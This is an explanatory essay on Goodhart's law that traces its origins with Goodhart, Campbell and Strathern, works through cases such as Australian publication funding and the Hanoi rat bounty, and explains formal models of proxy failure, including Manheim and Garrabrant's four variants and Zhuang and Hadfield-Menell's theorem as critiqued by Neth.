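# Goodhart's Law and the Preservation of Values

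## What it means for a measure to stand in for a value

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure tends to stop tracking a good once people use it to control or reward conduct. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and comes from a passing remark he made about the money supply in 1975. Others have applied the idea to schooling, policing, medicine and research, usually in a shorter wording that is not Goodhart's. Most people who invoke the law want to know how to choose better measures, but it also bears on the ethical question of what happens to the things we value when we start using our ways of judging them for other purposes.

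Suppose a university department wants to do good research. "Good research" is a stated good, a value as people name it before anyone says how to measure it. Members of the department would explain it differently, but most would mention findings that are true and were worth looking for. The head of department cannot read everything, and so counts publications. The count is a measure, which is any score, count, ranking, test or verdict that people use to judge how far a good is present. It is also a proxy, because the head uses it in place of a good that is harder to observe. There may be nothing wrong with this so far, since people who find things out usually publish them, and a head who knows the staff will not mistake a slow year on a hard problem for idleness.

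Suppose the university now announces that it will award money based on the publication count. The count becomes a target, meaning a measure that people are rewarded for raising or try to raise for its own sake. Philosophers distinguish what is good in itself from what is good only for what it leads to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) uses money as the standard example of the second. The publication count began as a sign of something good, as a thermometer reading is a sign of a warm room, and was not itself good in either way. Now a high count is worth having for the money it brings, even when the papers are poor. If the count then diverges from the quality of the research because people are chasing it or selecting on it, that divergence is proxy failure.

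From 1995, Australia included publications in its formula for dividing research money among universities, which had been based on past research income and numbers of postgraduates. Researchers soon worked out that each new paper was worth between $761 and $1061, according to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*. Linda Butler noted in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it. Between 1995 and 2000, the number of Australian papers doubled in the least prestigious quarter of journals, rose by half in the next quarter up, and rose by only a fifth in the top two quarters.

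It is less clear whether the research got worse. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler reports that the country's share of indexed papers rose by 25 per cent while other researchers cited them less often. Australia fell from sixth in citation impact among eleven OECD countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993. But that drop came before publications entered the formula, although the gap to ninth place kept widening afterwards. Longer time series show Australian research improving in quality as well as volume once funding followed performance. The journal figures are compatible with more good papers than before, among a still larger number of mediocre ones. They do establish that people responded to the target and that the typical paper appeared in a lower-ranked journal than before.

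### A remark about money

Goodhart wrote about a narrower subject, monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they chose an intermediate target they could manage, the quantity of money. The plan depended on the demand-for-money function, an equation that predicts how much money people and firms will hold at given incomes and interest rates. Goodhart recalled in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that he and his colleagues at the Bank of England published estimates in 1970 and found the equation quite stable, both for narrow money and for broad money, which includes deposits that earn interest. The Bank adopted broad money as its main gauge. It also used the result to argue against direct limits on bank lending, since if the equation held, interest rates alone could control the quantity of money.

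The limits were lifted in 1971. Over the next two years broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation broke down. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the reform itself. Banks were now free to compete, and they bid so hard for large deposits that some well-placed customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Each such loan increased the money supply without financing any spending. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank was not using to guide policy, kept working. Goodhart noticed the same pattern in other developed countries, where the worst breakdown almost always came in whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch.

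The remark appeared in Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper he first gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and later wrote in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that it rested on "just some limited empirical observation".

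The American economist Robert Lucas made a related, more systematic argument. People adapt their behaviour to the policy in force, so relationships estimated under one policy may fail under another. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the idea with wedding rings. Ring sales may well predict births a year or so later, but restricting them would not slow population growth, since couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Lucas's remedy was to build people's likely reactions into the models. Goodhart thought his own law also covered the conduct of the authorities, who often want to show that they have met their targets and may do nothing when they see others manipulating the figures. For example, a head of department whose budget depends on the publication count has little reason to ask whether researchers are inflating it with short papers.

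### Campbell's two claims

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar idea independently and probably earlier. Versions of it go back to 1969, and the best known is in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), which Campbell had presented in Hungary two years before. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell spoke of "laws" in the plural, and the passage does contain two claims, that the indicator becomes less informative and that the activity it monitors gets worse.

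Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that the police solve, shows both. Officers under pressure over a low rate could fail to record complaints, or delay recording them until they had solved the crime. The rate would then be misleading, though the policing may be no different. Campbell took a more troubling case from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, many of which Skolnick believed he had not committed. The pressure to raise the clearance rate had changed how the courts punished people.

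An activity can also suffer even when every entry in the record is true. When one employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the placements were real, but staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. An academic in the department who lists a paper twice makes the count wrong but doesn't affect the research. One who splits a single finding into three thin papers gives readers a worse account of it. Another might stop commenting on colleagues' drafts in order to write one more good article. The count would still be a fair guide to that person's own research, but the department would be a worse place to do research. An auditor could catch the duplicate entry, but stricter auditing would not prevent the thin papers or get the drafts read.

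Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. The most suggestive piece compares voting and census figures in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. The comparison covers only one city, and the two sets of figures differ in other ways too. Using an indicator for decisions is evidently not enough on its own to ruin it, since Campbell himself said the American cost-of-living index, which was in regular official use, seemed relatively immune to distortion. He wanted researchers to study what protected it.

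### From "regularity" to "measure"

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took it from Keith Hoskin, who had written about the history of accountability the year before. Her own example was the examination, which she traces to a 1792 proposal to mark all answers at Cambridge numerically, in a passage that Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reproduces. Once people could measure performance, they could set targets for it, and the more everyone expects a good result, the less the result distinguishes candidates. Even without cheating, if teaching improves until every candidate earns top marks, the examination no longer ranks them, although they have learned more than ever. By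 the 1990s, in her account, assessors were examining institutions and conflating the quality of research with the quality of the department that produced it.

Goodhart's sentence was about a statistical regularity, which is a relation between two things, such as broad money and incomes, over a period in which certain conditions held. The word "measure" in the slogan mentions only one of the two and leaves out the conditions, so it is easy to read the slogan as a warning against targets of any kind. Dan Davies objects to that reading in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of infections is a very good measure of progress towards eliminating smallpox. Central banks have mostly given up intermediate targets and now target inflation itself, which causes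 problems, but not the one Goodhart encountered. Davies concludes that people should target the thing they care about, not something they believe is related to it. On this view, "teaching to the test" is a misleading name for failing to test for the outcomes one wants.

That is good advice where someone can observe the thing itself. Even smallpox is a little harder to observe than it seems, because health officials count reports of infection, and a district that lost money for every report might send in fewer, much as the police Campbell described left complaints unrecorded. (Davies allows that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described.) Good research cannot be measured directly at all. Publications, citations, prizes and the opinions of colleagues are only indirect evidence of it, so a department that decided to target good research itself would still have to choose which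 evidence to use.

The slogan is also too strong. Goodhart wrote that a regularity "will tend to" collapse, while in Strathern's version the measure "ceases" to be good. In Goodhart's own case, the equation failed but the measure was still informative. Broad money surged and fell back before inflation did the same, and nearly all the British monetarists, who held that controlling the money supply was the way to control inflation, came out of the episode more convinced than before that broad money was the figure to watch. But the shorter wording applies much more widely, including to examination marks and panel grades, for which nobody ever estimated an equation.

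### What there is to preserve

Another of Campbell's cases is an experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, in which private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Most people thought this scandalous, but the contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, better scores on that one test. Both sides could say that the test determined whether the teaching had succeeded. The critics would have meant this in an evidential sense, that the test was a way of finding out whether the children had learned. The contractors would have meant it in a constitutive sense, that a high score was what made the teaching a success. Some verdicts are both, as when a committee's vote makes someone the winner of a prize and is also, at best,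 evidence that the winner's work was the finest.

Payments can distort expert judgements as easily as they distort counts. An assessment is instrumentalised when its verdicts depend partly on the rewards they bring someone, rather than only on the good being assessed. If the department replaced its publication count with a panel of its own professors, and each paper they graded outstanding brought a payment, they could inflate the grades without lying, simply by reading the doubtful cases generously. High stakes alone do not have this effect. An examiner's decision may end a surgeon's career and still depend only on the surgeon's competence. *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) describes an instrumentalised assessment on a national scale. In the audit of British universities, making work visible in order to know about it had merged with making it visible in order to control it.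 The audits seemed to test how well academics performed, but everyone knew that they tested how amenable academics were to audit.

The question is whether a good can survive once people use their way of assessing it for other ends, and whether its survival also requires keeping the means of determining it. "Survive" could refer to the value itself (whether good research is still worth doing, and what makes it good), to people's concern for the value (whether anyone in the department still wants to find things out), or to its realisation (the good research that people actually do).

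Caring about a value and realising it can easily occur separately. A department might lose all interest in research beyond the income it brings and still do good work for years because the formula happens to reward it. Another might be full of people who care about little except good research but have no time for it between grant applications. Good research is no less valuable in either department, so anyone there who complains that it is dying must mean that people care about it less or do less of it. The value itself is threatened only if what makes research good depends on the judgements or attitudes that the incentives have altered. If it does not, a corrupt panel obscures which research is good without changing what makes it good, and people can in principle start again with a better panel. If it does, a better panel may have nothing to find unless some of the old ways of judging have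 survived.

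## Four ways a measure and a value come apart

If a head of department ranks people by publication count and promotes whoever comes top, the count can mislead the head even if nobody changes how they work. Other failures happen only when someone acts to change the count, which can leave the research better, worse or unchanged. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants by what breaks the link between the measure and the good: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each involves a regulator, who uses the measure to choose or control things. The regulator wants some good but can observe only a proxy for it, and in the simplest case sets a threshold and accepts whatever meets it. Real cases often combine several variants.

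### Selecting for error

One can think of any inexact measure as the amount of the good plus an error. In the regressional variant, a regulator who picks the highest scores selects for both the good and the error.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a research post and the department scores each on their publications. Each applicant's score M is the sum of their ability V and an error E from luck, generous co-authors and so on. Ability and error are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add, so M follows a bell curve with a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.

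The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the top score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Since ability and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score, and the top scorer's expected ability is about 2.3. The most able applicant is usually someone else, with an ability of about 3.2.

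A head who expects the winner's ability to match the score of 4.6 will be disappointed, but the choice was still a good one. An applicant picked at random has an expected ability of 0, and nobody else on the list has a higher expected ability than the winner. A longer list widens the gap between score and ability, but it also raises the ability of the person hired. With ten applicants, the top score is about 2.2, the winner's ability about 1.1 and the best ability available about 1.5. With a million, the figures are about 6.9, 3.4 and 4.9. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but a head who knows how large the errors tend to be can allow for them, in this case by halving every score.

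The score becomes less useful for comparing the people at the top. Across all applicants, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. Within the top 1 per cent it is only about 0.3, because their scores hardly differ while their abilities still do. But their average ability is about 1.9, far above the average for all applicants.

### When more selection stops helping

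Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. Other distributions have thicker tails, so the probability of an extreme value falls off more slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the thickness of the error's tail can determine what happens as a regulator raises the required score. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure higher no longer improves the good, and strong when it becomes harmful. They distinguish the two by the correlation between the measure and the good among the highest scorers, which is close to zero in the weak form and negative in the strong form.

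With normal errors the correlation does fall to zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this form benign because the expected amount of the good keeps growing even as the measure becomes less informative. They also redefine the weak form as one where the good stays below its maximum however high the bar is set, and the strong form as one where the good falls to its minimum.

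The result changes when the error has a thicker tail. Suppose that ability ranges from 0 to 1 and that the error follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of the error being at least one unit larger is the same however large it already is. Once the bar is above 1, an applicant with an ability of 1 is more likely to clear it than one with an ability of 0, but by the same factor however high the bar is. Raising the bar further therefore neither raises nor lowers the expected ability of those who pass.

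Under a power law, very large errors are more common still. For example, the chance that an error exceeds a given size might be inversely proportional to that size raised to the power 2.5. If the bar is 10, an applicant with an ability of 1 needs an error of 9 and an applicant with an ability of 0 needs an error of 10, so the abler one is about 30 per cent likelier to pass. If the bar is 100, the abler one is only about 2.5 per cent likelier to pass. Nearly everyone who clears such a high bar does so because of a very large error, and these errors happen to able and less able people almost equally. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang raised the bar in a case like this, the expected ability of those who passed first rose and then fell back to the average for all applicants.

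They count this as strong, since a lower bar would have selected better people, but it is weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition because ability returns to its average rather than its minimum. The difference matters when deciding whether to use a measure at all. If the error is independent of ability, an abler applicant is always at least as likely to clear a given bar as a less able one, so those who clear it are on average at least as able as people chosen at random. Selection can do worse than a lottery only if the error depends on ability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the worst candidates' errors have the thickest tails, and the expected ability of those selected falls without limit as the bar rises.

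The good can have a thick tail too. If a few discoveries are worth vastly more than the rest and luck varies less, the highest scores mostly come from real discoveries, and the measure becomes more reliable the harder one selects on it. When both the good and the error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which is more likely to produce an extreme score.

Thin tails do not guarantee safety either. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the good and the error are normally distributed and correlated, with variances a and b and covariance c, which is negative when large errors tend to accompany small amounts of the good. Above a high bar m, the expected good is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). In the hiring example a and b are 1 and c is 0, which gives the factor of one half. They also assume that the good varies more than the error, which keeps the factor positive. Without that assumption, a = 1,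 b = 4 and c = −1.5 would give a factor of −¼, so raising the bar would lower the expected good among the people who clear it. That could happen in a department where the weakest researchers promoted their work so hard that they scored higher than the best.

These theorems assume particular distributions, and a regulator seldom knows the tail of the error in a real measure. But they still undermine the common argument that a measure is safe to optimise because it correlates well with the good. For a bounded good with thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting the top half of candidates but nothing narrower. They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure underestimated this drift. Over 100,000 settings, it had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual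 satisfaction. Yet the setting that scored highest on the measure produced a satisfaction of 986, while the best setting produced 56,539. They offer the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence about real platforms.

### Leaving the familiar range

In the hiring example, a score is ability plus error at every level. In the extremal variant, the relation between the measure and the good is different where the measure is very high. This can happen because someone fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases. Suppose a researcher's output in a year is worth p − p²/20, where p is the number of papers. One paper is worth 0.95, two are worth 1.8 and three are worth 2.55, so a straight line fits almost perfectly for a head who has only seen people write between one and three. The line predicts that twenty papers will be worth about 16. Under the formula they are worth zero, because they are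 written too hastily to have any value.

The relation between a measure and a value can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with a good that equals M + x up to some threshold and M + y beyond it. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Its readings are a reliable guide to damage up to that speed but underestimate it in stronger winds, so anyone who looks only at the highest readings is looking at the cases in which the instrument is wrong.

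More data from the ordinary range might not help, since the rule may be correct there. In the regressional case, the regulator can estimate the typical error and correct for it, but making a similar correction in the extremal case requires having observed some extreme cases or understanding why the relation holds.

### Changing the thing one measures

Choosing among applicants doesn't change them, but in the causal variant the regulator intervenes, and the intervention changes how the measure relates to the good. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be entirely accurate at first, but windmills affect the wind, and building enough of them in one area will make the model wrong.

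The intervention's effect depends on where it falls in the chain of causes. It may fall on a cause that the measure and the good share. Suppose a teacher uses a mock exam to predict results in the final, and each result is the sum of general test-taking skill and a factor specific to that exam. If the skill and the two specific factors vary equally and independently across students, the correlation between the two results is 0.5. If the teacher then coaches everyone to the same high level of general skill, only the specific factors still vary, and the correlation drops to zero. Results in both exams may well have improved, but the mock no longer predicts who will do best in the final.

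The regulator may instead intervene between the good and the measure. For example, research leads to manuscripts, which lead to publications. If a department hired an editor to get exactly four papers a year out of everyone, the number of publications would no longer depend on the research. Or the regulator may change the measure directly, as when a teacher raises grades. Restricting wedding rings to slow population growth would be this kind of mistake.

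Goodhart's own case was partly causal, because the Bank of England helped break the equation for broad money by acting on it. It was also partly adversarial, because the break depended on banks and customers seeking profit.

### Other people's aims

In the adversarial variant, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the breakdown, even if the regulator has offered the agent nothing. For example, a grants panel might try to score proposals on their quality but also be swayed by polish. A company that wants its drug studied could screen the proposals before they are submitted and put forward only those that are both polished and about the drug. The panel then selects for polish without meaning to and funds studies of the drug. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of case the closest to Campbell's law.

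More often the regulator creates the problem by rewarding a high score. In their model, the reward adds the regulator's measure to the agent's original goal. The agent then tries to raise the measure in a way the regulator had ignored. They call this the cobra effect, after a story that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to claim it. Agents can also raise the measure by selecting among existing cases. The employment office staff who concentrated on the easiest clients were selecting the people whose placements were the weakest evidence of the help they had received.

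The cobra story may be a legend, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it only supposedly historical, so a bounty in Hanoi is a better case. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells it from work by the historian Michael Vann. In the spring of 1902, French colonial officials who feared bubonic plague began to pay rat catchers for each dead rat. The catchers delivered more and more, but the number of rats underground did not seem to fall. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials asked for tails instead and opened the scheme to the public at one cent a tail. Residents soon brought in thousands. Then people noticed live rats without tails in the city, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed. Some residents began to farm rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and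 the rat population surged.

### One mechanism or four

John and colleagues believe that a single mechanism produces all such cases, from colonial bounties to the evolution of birds. In their terms, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents based on a proxy. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator, a smaller rat population was the goal, the people who brought in tails were the agents, and the number of tails was the proxy. The regulator and agents need not be people or even conscious.

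The paper's argument has three propositions. Proposition A holds that a regulator with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it. Officials could not count the rats continuously, and even with a count they would not have known whom to pay. A regulator also cannot foresee every consequence of what agents do. Choosing consistently among many options means ranking them, which in effect puts them all on one scale.

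According to proposition B, using a proxy to reward or select agents puts pressure on it to diverge from the goal. This requires that the proxy has consequences for the agents and that the system is complex enough to allow several ways of getting a high score. In Hanoi, sealing a sewer would have served the goal without affecting the proxy, killing a rat and handing in its tail served both, and breeding rats raised only the proxy. The officials wanted to encourage killing, but they paid for breeding at the same rate. Actions that raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort, and agents don't have to look for them deliberately, because they will eventually arrive at them through trial and error or natural selection.

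According to Proposition C, the proxy diverges when nothing counterbalances or constrains this pressure. A firm whose internal targets stray too far from profit may go bankrupt, which gives managers a reason to correct the targets. Some proxies are hard to fake because the good they measure produces them. Others inflate but remain informative, as when everyone's marks rise but better students still get higher ones.

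The four variants fit this scheme fairly well. In each, something raises the proxy without raising the goal by as much: chance error in the regressional variant, a change in the relation between the two in the extremal, the regulator's own action in the causal, and someone else's action in the adversarial. John and colleagues class regressional and extremal failures as problems of inference, which become failures in the world once someone acts on the faulty conclusion.

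One weakness of this unified account is that Proposition C is close to being true by definition, since one can always say that something must have constrained a proxy that held up. The proposition is informative only when someone can name the constraint beforehand. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis about complexity, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the whole mechanism would look like. The remedies also differ. Discounting every score by half deals with chance error, but no such discount would have helped the officials in Hanoi identify which rat tails came from farms.

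### Heuristics and opossums

The article appeared with twenty commentaries, some of which challenge its scope. The psychologist Bruce Burns pointed out that people constantly rely on proxies that do not appear to get worse through use. We often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a hospital may have its doctors choose a treatment for heart attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. Such heuristics sometimes fail, for instance when heavy news coverage makes a rare event seem common, but Burns suggested that they last because nobody involved has opposing aims. The doctors and the hospital both want the patients to live. On this view, the residents of Hanoi might have made the tail count work if they had cared as much as the officials about getting rid of rats, and the remedy for proxy failure may be to align people's goals instead of looking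 for a better proxy.

This does not refute the theory, which predicts pressure only where a proxy has consequences for the agents. If the hospital paid doctors for each patient the three questions classed as high-risk, the rule might well deteriorate. But Burns's explanation is incomplete, because shared goals protect against adversarial failures but not against chance error. In the hiring example, everyone could want the ablest person to get the job, and the top score would still be about twice the winner's expected ability.

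In their reply, John and colleagues doubted that heuristics belong in their framework, because they wanted proxies to be quantities. But they also distinguished open failures, where the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone optimising it, from closed failures, where optimisation makes the proxy worse. The misleading news coverage is an open failure and the Hanoi bounty is a closed one. The two can require opposite responses, since relying more heavily on a proxy tends to aggravate a closed failure but may be useful in an open one.

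The biologist Peter Nonacs denied that two of John and colleagues' animal examples were proxy failures. In the first, certain marsupial mothers bear more young than they have teats, and one observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Mothers in effect screen their young by speed, and the young have evolved exceptionally strong forearms, so a weak infant that puts its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one. The second example is the extravagant tails that peahens prefer. Nonacs argued that a peahen's goal is to have offspring that do well, and that sons with splendid tails do well because other peahens like them. In his view, the tail is therefore part of what she is after rather than a misleading sign of something else.

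John and colleagues answered that failure is always relative to a choice of regulator, goal and agent, and that no single choice is correct. A taste for long tails may benefit each peahen but still leave the population worse off than one on another island that never developed it. Their answer seems right, but it means that whether an animal case counts as a failure depends on which goal the biologist chooses to consider, whereas with people we can at least ask what they wanted.

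Even then, people may dispute the answer. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, thought that the tail count in Hanoi was not a faulty proxy. The officials were trying to build an ideal France in Asia, but French sewers in a tropical climate made a perfect home for rats, and he thought no way of counting rats could have made that goal workable. He saw the residents' conduct less as greed than as a way of keeping everyone happy under impossible demands. He cited an experiment in which people could earn money by misreporting a coin toss. They did so when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when the rules were clear and fair. The unsuitable sewers may explain why Hanoi had so many rats, but not why rat farms appeared only after the officials started paying for tails. John and colleagues agreed that some goals should be abandoned, but not that the proxy is therefore not at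 fault.

### What each variant spoils

All four variants treat the good as fixed. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, it is a function that assigns a value to every possible state of the world, and neither the regulator nor the agents can change that function. "Harm" can therefore only mean that people end up with less of the good. The models cannot represent a department whose members gradually stop caring about good research and start caring about the count instead, a change that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

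Regressional failure does not reduce the value being measured. The applicants are as able as they were before anyone scored them, and the department just gets someone less able than the top score suggested. An extremal failure is also harmless until someone acts on it, but a head who demanded twenty papers a year from everyone could ruin a department that had been doing well with three.

With causal and adversarial failures, the effect on the good depends on how people raise the measure. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid its typists by the keystroke, and they apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. That made the count worthless and cost the firm money, but the letters were no worse. The employment office's staff diverted effort from the people who most needed it. The rat farmers added to the rat population that officials wanted to reduce. An intervention can also improve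 the good while making the measure uninformative, as better teaching does once every candidate earns top marks.

Most of these failures can happen without anyone intending harm. Regressional and extremal failures need only someone who selects. A causal failure needs someone to act, but the planner who builds too many windmills is trying to generate electricity. The adversarial variant needs only conflicting interests, not deliberate scheming, although there were schemers in Hanoi. John and colleagues describe fish in which females prefer redder males, apparently because the usual red pigments are a sign of fitness. Some males have evolved the ability to make other pigments that look much the same and may take fewer resources to produce. Their interests conflict with those of the females.

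## When maximising a partial measure makes things worse

Maximising a publication count can do harm even when the count is accurate. Researchers who spend more time writing additional papers have less time for things the count omits, such as making each paper significant and original.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They had in mind a designer who cannot tell a machine everything that matters, but the mathematics does not depend on this. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth also applies the model to test scores, step counts and citations. Neth accepts its central theorem but argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell misidentified the condition under which maximising a proxy makes things worse.

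### Why the omitted features fall to the bottom

The model describes a state of the world by a list of numbers called features. Each represents something that affects how good the state is, such as one person's well-being or the amount of beauty in the world. The true utility function assigns each state an overall value based on all the features. The proxy depends on only some of them, usually the ones people can measure. Both functions increase when any feature they depend on increases and the others stay the same.

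Resources are finite, so a cost function, which also rises with every feature, rules out states whose cost is too high. Each feature has a lower bound too. For example, a department cannot publish fewer than zero papers. States that meet both constraints are feasible. Someone then moves from one feasible state to another until the proxy is as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. If one were above its bound, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. Using those resources to increase a feature that the proxy does depend on would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum. This holds however small the gain from each trade, so the process continues to the lower bound instead of stopping at a reasonable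 compromise.

The proof requires the proxy to increase with the features it includes, but true utility need not increase with them. The proof therefore also covers a proxy whose features have no value in themselves. If only x matters, but people maximise y because the two have usually been correlated, then the proxy omits x, and x ends at its lower bound. Neth suggests that this helps explain why correlations disappear under optimisation, as they do in some of the variants that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

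But the theorem describes only where the process ends. It does not show how fast the process gets there or by what path, so a head of department cannot use it to predict whether the damage will start this year or in fifty years. Many real attempts to raise a measure stop well short of the limit because the money runs out or a new head has other ideas.

An omitted feature can also reach its lower bound without making things worse. Suppose x and y cannot fall below zero, x + y can be at most 5, and true utility is x + 2y. Maximising y alone leads to x = 0 and y = 5, which is also the best feasible state because each unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x. An argument against maximising proxies therefore needs a further premise about how much the omitted features matter.

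### Happiness and beauty

Neth's main example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and together they are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. True utility is x + y. The proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. In the best feasible state, both features are about 3.32 and utility is about 6.64. Maximising happiness pushes beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so utility is also about 4.25.

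Suppose people start at (3, 3), where utility is 6. If they first use their spare resources to increase happiness, it rises to about 3.58 and utility to 6.58, which is close to the best possible. After that, increasing happiness further means reducing beauty. Cutting beauty from 3 to 2 raises happiness to 4 and brings utility back to 6. Cutting it from 2 to 1 adds only another 0.17 to happiness, and giving up the last unit adds less than 0.08.

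Now suppose that they start at (2, 2), where utility is 4. Spending the spare resources takes them to (4, 2) and a utility of 6, and then comes the same slide to 4.25. They end up slightly better off than when they began, though much worse off than they were on the way. (The model doesn't fix the route. People who sacrificed beauty from the outset would reach the same corner without passing through the good states.)

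Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a larger example, an online service that chooses what content to show. Its true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They tried every pair of these as the proxy, and each time true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

### Too weak and too strong

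Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed the condition that Neth calls Compactness. It holds if, for every level of utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and satisfy the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact. Here, compact means that the set contains its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that exceeds the cost limit or is bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation, because a trade that was worthwhile at first stops being so.

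They proved that Compactness holds if and only if, for any proxy and any level of utility, however low, maximising the proxy will bring true utility down to that level or below, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. In the happiness and beauty example, which satisfies Compactness, maximising happiness would reduce utility to about −5.7 if beauty could fall to −10.

In Neth's example, however, beauty cannot fall below zero, and people who start at (2, 2) end up better off. Compactness still holds, because it does not depend on the lower bounds. So compactness does not guarantee that maximising a proxy makes things worse. Neth also gives a case in which maximising the proxy does no harm. The cost limit is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Compactness holds, but maximising y leads to the best feasible state, where x is zero and y is about 3.58.

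Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any true utility function that has a worst possible level. If utility can never fall below 0, every state within the cost limit has a utility of at least 0, and without the lower bounds those states extend downwards for ever. Neth replaces x + y in the original example with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks the states in the same order as before, so the best state is still at about (3.32, 3.32) and maximising happiness still leads to the same bad corner, but Compactness now fails. This objection seems decisive, because whether people end up worse off does not depend on how low utility falls in states they would never reach.

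### Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state where true utility is highest has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their lower bounds, so it cannot lead to the best state when Minimal Balance holds. Neth defends the condition by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a fixed budget. The best agreement would surely give something to the parties whom the proxy does not represent. The analogy is only suggestive, because features, unlike people, have no claim to a share. In the x + 2y examples, one feature rightly gets nothing.

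If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy must end in a worse state than the one it began in. The condition holds if some omitted feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. It uses the starting state for comparison because falling short of the best state may not be a serious objection, since almost everything people do falls short of it. From (3, 3) the condition holds, because the best state without beauty has a utility of 4.25, which is less than the starting utility of 6. From (2, 2) it fails, because 4.25 is more than the starting utility of 4. For a department, the condition would be that no quantity of utterly insignificant papers could add up to research as good as its present research, which is true of most departments.

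With only two features, Actual Balance nearly restates its conclusion, since the state that maximises happiness is also the best state without beauty. Its advantage is that people can often judge whether the condition holds without writing down a utility function, by asking whether losing one particular thing altogether would leave them worse off than they are now, whatever they got in return.

Actual Balance is also stricter than the argument requires. Suppose a department would manage well with either seminars or comments on each other's drafts, but badly with neither. Neither feature would then satisfy Actual Balance, although maximising the publication count would eliminate both and leave the department worse off. The argument would still work if every state with all the omitted features at their lower bounds were worse than the present one.

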